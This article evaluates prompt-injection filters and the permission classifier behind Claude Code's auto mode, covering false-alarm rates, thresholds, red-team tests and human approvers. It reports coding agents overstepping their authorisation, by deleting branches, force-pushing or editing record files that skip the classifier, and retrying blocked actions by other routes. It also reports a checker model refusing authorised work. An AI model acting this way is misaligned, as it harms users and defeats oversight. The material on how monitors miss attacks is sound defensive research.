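In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) consider a company that sells access to a language model and runs one filter over every request. Much of that traffic is chat from people who type their own questions and have little reason to attack themselves, so almost every flag on a chat message would be a false alarm. Injections mainly threaten requests in which a program combines its own instructions with outside text, such as a document to summarise.

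Their benchmark covers both chat and application traffic. The chat data is all benign and includes real conversations with online chatbots. For most of the attacks, the researchers added a new task to an ordinary application request in one of four ways: with no introduction, after an order to ignore earlier instructions, after a fake answer to the original task, or after both. The training and evaluation data come from different sources and word the order to ignore instructions differently, so a filter can't do well just by memorising one phrase. The evaluation sample has about 24,000 cases but no tool calls or multi-turn conversations, which limits how far the results apply to agents.

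Jacob and colleagues first tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, at three thresholds. The table applies the error rates they measured to 10,000 inputs, 100 of which are attacks.

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.91% | 23 | 288 | 7.3% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.80% | 17 | 178 | 8.7% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.03% | 13 | 102 | 11.2% |

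From the first row to the last, the number of attacks PromptGuard catches falls from 23 to 13, while precision rises by less than four percentage points. An operator still gets eight false alarms for each attack caught. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at an FPR of 1% on its own data, more than five times what Jacob and colleagues measured.

Tightening the threshold further, to an FPR of 0.1%, gives a better tradeoff. PromptGuard's recall was 9.4% at that rate, so the operator would miss three or four more attacks but avoid about 92 of the remaining 102 false alarms, and precision would be 49%. At 0.05%, recall drops to 1.5% and precision to 24%, because a handful of benign inputs score higher than nearly every attack. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't always improve precision, and when it does, the recall lost for a given gain varies, so researchers need to report several points on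 the curve.

### What a stronger filter gains

Jacob and colleagues also trained their own filters on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The best one uses Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 30 times as many parameters as PromptGuard. A smaller version uses DeBERTa, the type of model many released filters use.

| Filter | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
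| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, Llama | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

AUROC is a poor guide to how many attacks a filter catches at a low false-positive rate (FPR). PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield has an AUROC of 0.976 but no usable threshold at an FPR of 0.05%, because only a threshold of 1.0, the maximum score, would bring its FPR that low.

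If one input in a thousand is an attack, lowering the Llama version's FPR raises its precision from 9% at an FPR of 1% to 15% at 0.5%, 40% at 0.1% and 49% at 0.05%. At 0.05%, however, it misses more than a quarter of the attacks it caught at 0.1%. The 0.05% result also depends on very little data, since that rate would be at most 12 false alarms even if every case in the evaluation sample were benign.

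Two filters can have the same precision but very different recall, so both measures are needed to compare them. When 1% of inputs are attacks, PromptGuard at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the Llama filter at a rate of 1% both have a precision of about 49%, but PromptGuard catches 9% of the attacks and the Llama filter catches 95%.

When Jacob and colleagues left chat data out of the training set, the filter raised more false alarms on chat messages but caught more attacks in application requests. At the strictest threshold, it caught 70.9% of those attacks when trained without chat data and 53.7% when trained with it. A developer whose product has no chat traffic would do better with the version trained without chat data.

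### Ordinary and difficult prompts in PIDS-Bench

PromptShield gives one FPR for all its benign data. Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to show how much that rate varies between kinds of benign prompt. Its main corpus has 35,000 prompts, and 53% of the 3,918 in the test portion are injections. Five further sets each examine one possible weakness:

- 1,472 benign prompts that resemble attacks
- 405 attacks disguised with altered spelling, lookalike letters or invisible characters
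- 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks
- 1,998 prompts in unusual formats, for example wrapped in JSON like the output of a tool
- 2,297 prompts chosen to balance the types of attack

Shire and Kim took 872 of the benign prompts that resemble attacks from public collections of chats and instructions, selecting them by topic, such as security or the design of system prompts. They wrote the other 600 to be as confusing as possible. One of them checked 200 of the prompts and confirmed 197 as benign. A second annotator, who saw neither the first labels nor any detector's output, agreed with the first on 199 of the 200, so wrong labels can't explain much of the results below.

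The paper's best filter, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, falls in precision from 0.893 to 0.070 as attacks become rarer, while its likelihood ratio stays at about 75. Its recall is about 98%, so that ratio implies an FPR of about 1.3%. The paper's appendix gives the same rate for ordinary benign prompts, most of them from the main test set. Precision therefore falls to 0.070 even without difficult benign prompts.

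On the 872 externally sourced prompts about security and related topics, the same filter has a false-positive rate of 31.4%. The table weights the two rates by each group's share of the benign traffic, the same calculation as for AgentDrift's hard negatives.

| Security-related share of benign prompts | FPR | Precision with 10% attacks | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 89% | 43% | 7.0% |
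| 5% | 2.8% | 80% | 26% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 8.8% | 55% | 10% | 1.1% |
| All | 31.4% | 26% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

The FPR doubles once about one benign prompt in 23 is a difficult one. A travel agency's chatbot probably receives a much smaller share of such prompts, while a support tool for software developers could easily receive a larger one. In the bottom row, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by only 3.1. The 31.4% FPR comes from a threshold of 0.5, and the 1.3% FPR from thresholds tuned on separate data. This difference hardly matters, because the tuned thresholds gave an FPR of 32.8% on the difficult prompts.

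### Why no threshold met both targets

Shire and Kim looked for a threshold at which a filter would have an F1 of at least 0.95 and flag no more than 10% of the externally sourced prompts. None of the three filters they trained had such a threshold, even when they repeated the training five times. At thresholds that met the F1 target, DeBERTa flagged at least 22.6% of these prompts, the smaller DistilBERT at least 27.7%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies at least 24.1%.

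In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the difficult benign prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a probability of at most 0.1. Because few scores fell in between, a slightly higher threshold would clear almost none of the prompts it wrongly flagged. These errors may come from individual words, since the word-frequency classifier treats words such as "tool", "disregard" and "system" as strong signs of an attack. It gave a probability of 0.85 to a request that a careful developer would make, for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking.

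The F1 target makes the conclusion look a little worse than it is for someone who expects few attacks. A filter with no false alarms needs a recall of 90.5% to reach an F1 of 0.95, so one with a recall of 79% would fail, although many operators would be delighted with it. Without the F1 target, Shire and Kim found a threshold at which DistilBERT had a recall of 79% and an FPR of no more than 5% on the whole set of 1,472 difficult prompts. However, they chose that threshold using the labels, which are not available in live use.

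Adding 419 benign examples with security language to the training data cut DeBERTa's FPR from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on externally sourced prompts. A developer who tested the retrained filter only on the first group would wrongly conclude that false alarms had almost stopped.

### Tool outputs from two agent benchmarks

Agents mostly read records, lists and confirmations, which look different from the prompts in PromptShield and PIDS-Bench. To test fifteen released filters on such text, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model. There was no attacker in the environment, so every output was benign. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed.

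An earlier method searched each output for the attack's text, but it missed the longer attacks because AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats an output. The method labelled those attacks benign, so catching one would have counted as a false alarm.

| Set | Benign | Injected | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, clean | 339 | 0 | 0% |
| AgentDojo, three attack templates | 585 | 432 | 42% |
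| AgentDojo, five other templates | 975 | 720 | 42% |
| τ-bench | 1,533 | 584 | 28% |
| BIPIA | 1,200 | 2,435 | 67% |
| READMEs, emails and web pages | 7,504 | 0 | 0% |

BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Attacks make up a far larger share of the test data than is likely in real use, but this doesn't affect recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

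The next table gives results for eight of the filters. The second and third columns use each filter's default threshold, and the others use the threshold that flags 1% of the benign outputs in the same set. A blocked task is a clean AgentDojo task with at least one flagged output.

| Filter | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | Clean AgentDojo tasks blocked | Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | Recall at 1% FPR, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
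|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
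| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

The newest filters made for agents are much better than the older ones. At a recall of 82.2% and an FPR of 1%, Horizon-Labs would have a precision of 45% if one output in a hundred contained an attack, and 7.6% if one in a thousand did. Its precision may be higher at the default threshold, where it flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but 0.7% of the τ-bench outputs and 1.1% of the general text.

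The filters' recall rankings differ sharply across benchmarks. PIGuard has the highest recall of the fifteen on BIPIA and nearly the lowest on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, which probably explains its high recall on BIPIA. Horizon-Labs had trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its public training sources and any of the benchmarks' attacks.

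Having seen an attack in training did not help PIGuard much when the text around it was new. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench outputs, but as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had seen and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't. Liu also found that InjecGuard and PIGuard return identical scores, so PromptShield's result for InjecGuard is a fourth result for PIGuard. Across the four benchmarks, the filter's recall at an FPR of 1% is 2%, 20%, 53% and 95%.

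The filters' rankings by false-positive rate (FPR) are more consistent across benchmarks than their rankings by recall. Liu ranked the filters by FPR on AgentDojo and on τ-bench and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's τ was 0.67 for FPR but 0.28 for recall at an FPR of 1%. A team may therefore learn more from another agent benchmark about a filter's false alarms than about its ability to catch attacks.

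### The few benign cases behind a 1 percent threshold

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used for the test, and acknowledges that this favours the filters. Jacob and colleagues did the same, and wrote afterwards that they should have used separate validation data. Choosing a threshold this way fixes the measured FPR at 1% for that sample, but the FPR in live use may be different.

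The benign sample used to set a 1% threshold is often tiny. Liu used the 339 outputs only for the default thresholds, and set the 1% thresholds for AgentDojo on a set with 585 benign outputs, where 1% is five. Those 585 must be the same 195 outputs repeated three times, because Liu called an output benign only if it exactly matched the clean version, and the set combines three attack templates. With 195 distinct outputs, a 1% limit allows only one to be falsely flagged, since two would be just over 1%.

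How far off could the true rate be? If k of n benign cases score above a threshold chosen on those same cases, a new case from the same source will do so with an average probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

The table applies this to four samples and adds a 95% range for the true FPR, assuming that the cases are independent.

| Sample | Benign cases | Cases above the threshold | Average FPR on new cases | Range |
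|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like the training data | 40 | 0 | 2.4% | 0.1% to 8.8% |
| Queries to special-purpose agents | 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Distinct AgentDojo outputs | 195 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| τ-bench outputs | 1,533 | 15 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% on a test set with only 40 benign prompts. A single false alarm would be an FPR of 2.5%, so the reported figure is the recall with no false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 benign queries to choose a threshold with an FPR of at most 1%, then measured performance on other queries. This is better practice because a bad threshold shows up in the results.

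Recall is just as sensitive to a few benign cases. Liu also gave Llama 3.1 8B the user's request and asked it to judge each tool output. It caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate. The 95% interval for that recall runs from 26.6% to 75.2%, because adding or removing a few high-scoring benign outputs moves the threshold a long way.

### Taking a threshold to new text

More benign cases of the same kind would narrow those ranges, but they wouldn't show how the filters handle other kinds of text. *Confidently Wrong* tests this by setting each filter's threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, then using the same threshold on new text. The new text included 778 harmless emails and tables from BIPIA and 339 prompts from NotInject, a collection of benign requests containing words common in injections. The attacks in this table are BIPIA documents with scams or misinformation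 added.

| Filter | FPR on documents | FPR on NotInject | Recall on documents | Likelihood ratio on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 0.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 14.5% | 19.2% | 78.3% | 5.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2.7% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3.7 |

When one document in a hundred contains an attack, the larger Prompt Guard 2 has a precision of 5% at its measured false-positive rate. Its precision would have been 44% if that rate had stayed at 1%. ProtectAI v2 has a likelihood ratio below 1, so a document it flags is slightly less likely to contain an attack than one picked at random.

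A threshold can also be stricter than necessary. With a threshold chosen on the same kind of prompts, a general language model acting as a judge flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless documents, when the limit was 1%. It caught 53% of the scams and misinformation, and a lower threshold would probably have caught more without exceeding the limit.

Akinrele and Gowda found that the best filter can also depend on the test data. They compared filters at a false-positive rate of 1% on several test sets, with a separate threshold for each set. On data like its training set, DeBERTa caught 74% of the attacks, while RoBERTa, a similar model, caught 55%. On new data with ordinary instructions as the benign class, DeBERTa fell to 34% and RoBERTa to 44%. When the benign class was NotInject, the scanner in LLM Guard, a widely available toolkit that uses ProtectAI v2, caught none of the attacks, while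 a basic word-frequency model caught 23%.

Input length also affects false-positive rates. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost nothing in Liu's clean tool outputs, but in *LongPIBench* (2026) it flagged 41% of benign inputs in résumé screening, 73% in code review, 75% in paper reviewing and 95% in email summarisation. This is possibly because such filters split long text into pieces and flag the whole text if any piece looks malicious, so each added piece is another chance for a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a filter checking 402 overlapping pieces of a 2,000-word document, with an FPR of 1% on each, would flag 98% of harmless documents.

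*Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports recall at a stated false-positive rate (FPR) and names the texts used to set the threshold. *Gate AI* uses a single threshold for all its data sources, then calculates the threshold each source would have needed alone. If these differ widely, one threshold won't suit every source. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies jailbreak detectors, sets thresholds once on 200 prompts from an instruction data set and once on prompts from real users, and measures the resulting FPR on separate prompts each time. The real prompts are the more useful test, though a 1% FPR on 200 prompts is only two false positives.

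### Whether difficult prompts exaggerate false alarms

A vendor could object that no deployment's traffic resembles NotInject or the difficult part of PIDS-Bench. Researchers collected those prompts because they expected filters to misclassify them, so a high FPR on them is weak evidence of a high FPR in ordinary use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* accepts this point for tests of impersonation defences and recommends calculating precision from the false alarms expected in the deployment's own benign traffic, over a plausible range of attack rates.

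Shire and Kim agree that their figures aren't forecasts. They recommend treating the rate for externally sourced prompts as the more conservative guide and the rate for the whole difficult set as a worst case. The objection is therefore valid against reading 31.4% as the share of all requests that a filter would block. But it doesn't show that 1.3% is the right figure, because the ordinary prompts are unusually easy. GPT-4o-mini produced them by paraphrasing text from the same collections that supplied the training data.

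Filters also fail on benign text that nobody chose for its difficulty. In PIDS-Bench, the word-frequency classifier flagged none of the benign medical texts but 25% of the legal ones, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT also flagged an average of 25% of the legal texts, though the rate varied a lot between training runs. Liu's tool outputs are whatever the tools return, and JasperLS flagged 93% of them on τ-bench. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

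Researchers can unknowingly make benign examples too easy to classify. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the standard test, the benign examples come from the same sessions as the attacks, either before the injection arrives or later, when the agent reads an ordinary output. A classifier can then separate the two classes partly by position, length or formatting, and it will raise false alarms on harmless text that shares those features with the injections.

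An overestimated false-positive rate (FPR) matters less when a flag only triggers a second check, as it does with the prompt-injection classifiers that Anthropic runs on tool outputs in many of its products. In Liu's setting, a flag stops the task, so an operator needs a fairly accurate FPR before turning the filter on.

The weighted average used for PIDS-Bench can include difficult prompts without treating them as typical. An operator can estimate the share of each kind of text in its own traffic and weight the error rates accordingly, as Abbasi and colleagues' results for hard negatives also suggest. Agent operators have a simpler option that needs no attacks. Liu recommends running the filter on the agent's own tool outputs and counting the blocked tasks.

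AgentDojo presents its outputs as lists of labelled fields. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate (FPR) at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall, which raised its likelihood ratio from 3.7 to 11. At an FPR of 1%, however, it still caught only 3% of the injections.

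## Claude Code's auto mode, tested on real traffic and against human reviewers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier that checks what the agent is about to do, whereas prompt-injection filters check text before an agent reads it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

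Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms on employees' ordinary work, where dangerous actions are presumably rare, and its misses on separate collections of dangerous actions.

### How the classifier decides

Many tool calls skip the classifier. Claude Code always allows file reads and searches, and it allows edits inside the project directory because a developer can review them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, a language model is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs only "block" or "allow". An allowed call runs at once. If the output is "block", the model gets the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. ADR at Uber also runs a quick check before a slow one, but it checks a session's actions only after they have happened.

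The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and leaves out tool outputs because injected instructions arrive in them. A separate probe scans those outputs and adds a warning when one looks like an injection. Leaving out this material means the classifier lacks some facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whose job that is.

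More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. In one logged incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. The same command can therefore be fine in one session and harmful in another, depending on what the user authorised.

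### Three test sets instead of one

| Stage | FPR, 10,000 real tool calls | FNR, 52 real overeager actions | FNR, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's employees. The synthetic leaks are generated attempts to send private data out, for example by pushing code to an untrusted server, and many are disguised.

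A natural sample of 10,000 calls would probably contain too few dangerous ones to measure recall. With separate sets, Anthropic could collect dangerous actions wherever it found them and still measure the FPR on normal work. Pooling the three sets would have given misleading results, with 9.5% of the calls dangerous and a classifier precision of 96%.

The separate sets can't provide the precision in use, because they contain no information about prevalence. The next table applies both stages' recall of 83% and FPR of 0.4% to 100,000 calls.

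| Prevalence | Dangerous calls | Blocked | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Precision of first stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 8 | about 2 | 400 | 2% | 0.1% |

The second stage raises the likelihood ratio from 11 to about 207. Of the calls that the first stage flags, it wrongly confirms about 4.7% of the harmless ones and lets through about 11% of the dangerous ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it removes about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 calls but lets through ten more dangerous calls, so whether it is worth using depends on what those ten calls do.

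The 17% is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in only 52 actions, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, which isn't a whole number, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, any miss rate in that interval gives a precision between about 15% and 18%, so the small sample has little effect on precision. But the number of dangerous calls that go through could be anywhere from half to nearly twice what the table shows, which matters a lot for safety.

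Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and explains most of the misses it examined. The classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push that overwrites a repository's history, even though the user never mentioned force-pushing. Attempts to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

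### Labels in the real traffic

Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 real calls were harmless. It may have counted every blocked call as a false alarm, which would give about 40 false alarms, but some of those blocks could have been correct. If ten of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would have blocked about eight of them, leaving 32 false alarms and an FPR of 0.32%.

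That reading also limits how common dangerous calls can have been. The classifier blocked 40 calls, so at a recall of 83% the sample contained at most about 48 dangerous ones, or 0.5%. If there had been 100, it would have blocked about 83. The top row of the table would therefore not describe Anthropic's own traffic. If someone instead reviewed the calls and removed the dangerous ones, this limit does not apply, and the 0.4% depends on that person's judgement.

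It is also unclear whether the sample includes the file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half of the sampled calls skipped it, the FPR on the calls it checks would be 0.8%.

The 52 dangerous actions all come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Those probably look more ordinary, and the classifier may miss more of them. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so some of the 83% may reflect fitting to these cases.

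### What a false alarm costs when the agent can retry

A precision of 17% means about five wrong blocks for each correct one. That would be a real burden if analysts had to review them. In auto mode, the agent receives the block as the result of its tool call, along with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the boundary. Anthropic says a false alarm results in a single retry.

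Letting the agent retry after a block makes a large difference in long sessions. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A system that ended the session at the first block would therefore cut short a third of these sessions. With retries, each session would instead have an average of 0.4 unnecessary detours.

Frequent blocks are therefore weak evidence that the classifier is catching actions it should block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at an FPR of 0.4%, false positives alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls. Gusto would have to examine the blocked calls to know which explanation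 is right.

Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. A retry usually resembles the call the classifier just blocked, so three false alarms in a row are more likely than they would be if each had an independent 0.4% chance. If each retry had a 50% chance of another wrong block, a quarter of all false alarms would end with an interruption.

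A retry also gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The classifier probably judges repeated attempts more consistently than independence implies, which would lower the figure, though the agent may also vary its approach. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, watched the agent carry on another way, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

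Retries can work well when the reason for a block is specific. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a compiled deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. CAPER, the paper's approval system, ran each command in a sandbox, found the damage and blocked the command. The agent then copied the source files itself in the first case, and in the second it backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

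### A stress test in which most actions are unauthorised

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that leave the limits of the task vague. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up code branches and stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with nearly the same name. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many objects they could affect, and whether they concern a development or a production system. For each request, a reference answer lists the objects the agent may change.

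The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions and 22 of the 111 authorised ones, so its recall was 19.0% and its false positive rate was 19.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio slightly below 1. Its precision was 55% (27/49). Blocking actions at random would have done just as well, because 56% of all the actions were unauthorised.

Prevalence can't explain this result, because a higher share of dangerous actions raises precision. With 56% of actions dangerous, the error rates from Anthropic's own tests would have given 99.6% precision, but the error rates here were different.

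Part of the gap comes from actions that skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it often edited the file where the simulated system kept its records, which auto mode treats as an ordinary edit inside the project. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of those 93 were unauthorised. On the 160 actions the classifier checked, recall was 29.7% and the FPR was 31.9%, still no better than chance.

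Results also differed between tasks, which the total doesn't show. For job cancellation, the classifier caught 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and blocked 6 of 57 authorised ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. For service restarts, it caught one of four unauthorised actions and blocked 13 of 40 authorised ones. Some of those 13 are repeats, because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted as a new action.

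Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate of 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Claude Opus judged which actions were unauthorised, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50. Ji and colleagues say the reference answers come from mechanically applying the limits in each request.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute that in a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of them broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, but the reference answer allowed it to delete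 only files belonging to that user, a limit no classifier could have inferred.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Test of Claude Code | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions | Recall | FPR | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 111 | 19% | 20% | 56% | 55% |
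| Ji and colleagues, checked actions | 91 | 69 | 30% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 52 | 46% | 37% | 32% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, rules added | 24 | 52 | 92% | 2% | 32% | 96% |

The improvement is an upper estimate because the added rules were complete and came from the reference answers. The results from this small sample are also somewhat noisy. In three rounds on the same 24 actions with the original requests, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 actions.

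The missing rules only partly explain the classifier's misses. Anthropic says the classifier should treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, and that a vague request to clean up branches should not permit a mass deletion. Applying this strictly would have blocked most of the out-of-scope actions, but also many of the authorised ones, because the agent had guessed those targets too. Nothing in the classifier's input distinguishes the two kinds of action, so a stricter setting can only reduce misses by adding false alarms.

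A comparison by Yang and colleagues unintentionally illustrates the same point. When they replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24. But the new model refused to answer whenever a call reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

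The added rules also changed the agents' behaviour. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action, making this the safest of all the runs. About 6% of Claude Code's authorised actions were still blocked. Because prevalence had dropped to zero, every block was a false alarm and precision was also zero.

### Synthetic attacks by two outside firms

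Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired two firms to attack it. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the strengthened version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The article gives no FPR for the strengthened version, so readers can't tell whether it also blocks more harmless calls.

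Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If the ten tries of each injection tend to have the same result, the data are closer to 72 independent tests, and the rate could be as high as about 4%.

Zero successes are also weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. The models themselves resisted almost every injection, so the classifier had hardly any hijacked actions to catch.

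### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

Whether a miss rate of 17% or 11% is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved the command. The classifier later judged the same commands.

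| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%, a gap too wide to be due to chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

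The study measured only recall, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the study for either the testers or the classifier. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts, for various reasons, and the classifier blocks about 0.4% of real calls. These figures suggest the classifier would have kept its advantage if the study had counted false alarms, but they come from different users and different calls.

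Testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. That late in a session, the dangerous command was at most one prompt in 51. The decline could come from the rarity of danger, tiredness, or a habit of clicking approve. It could also arise partly because people who approve quickly go through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers who get that far.

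### How much of this is the low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, and results from a public game seem to fit this pattern. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of them on average. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous prompt per session, missed 86% of those prompts.

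The two differ in many ways besides prevalence. Unlike the testers, the players knew they were looking for threats. A run of the game lasted about ten decisions, too short for much fatigue, though the time limit must have caused some errors. The game froze for a few seconds after a mistake, so players learned at once that they had been wrong. The commands also differed. Players missed only 11.7% of the plainly destructive ones, which are probably the closest match to the testers' "clearly dangerous" command, but they missed a harmless-looking script that sent data to an outside server 64.7% of the time.

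High recall in the game often came with false alarms. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked the routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time.

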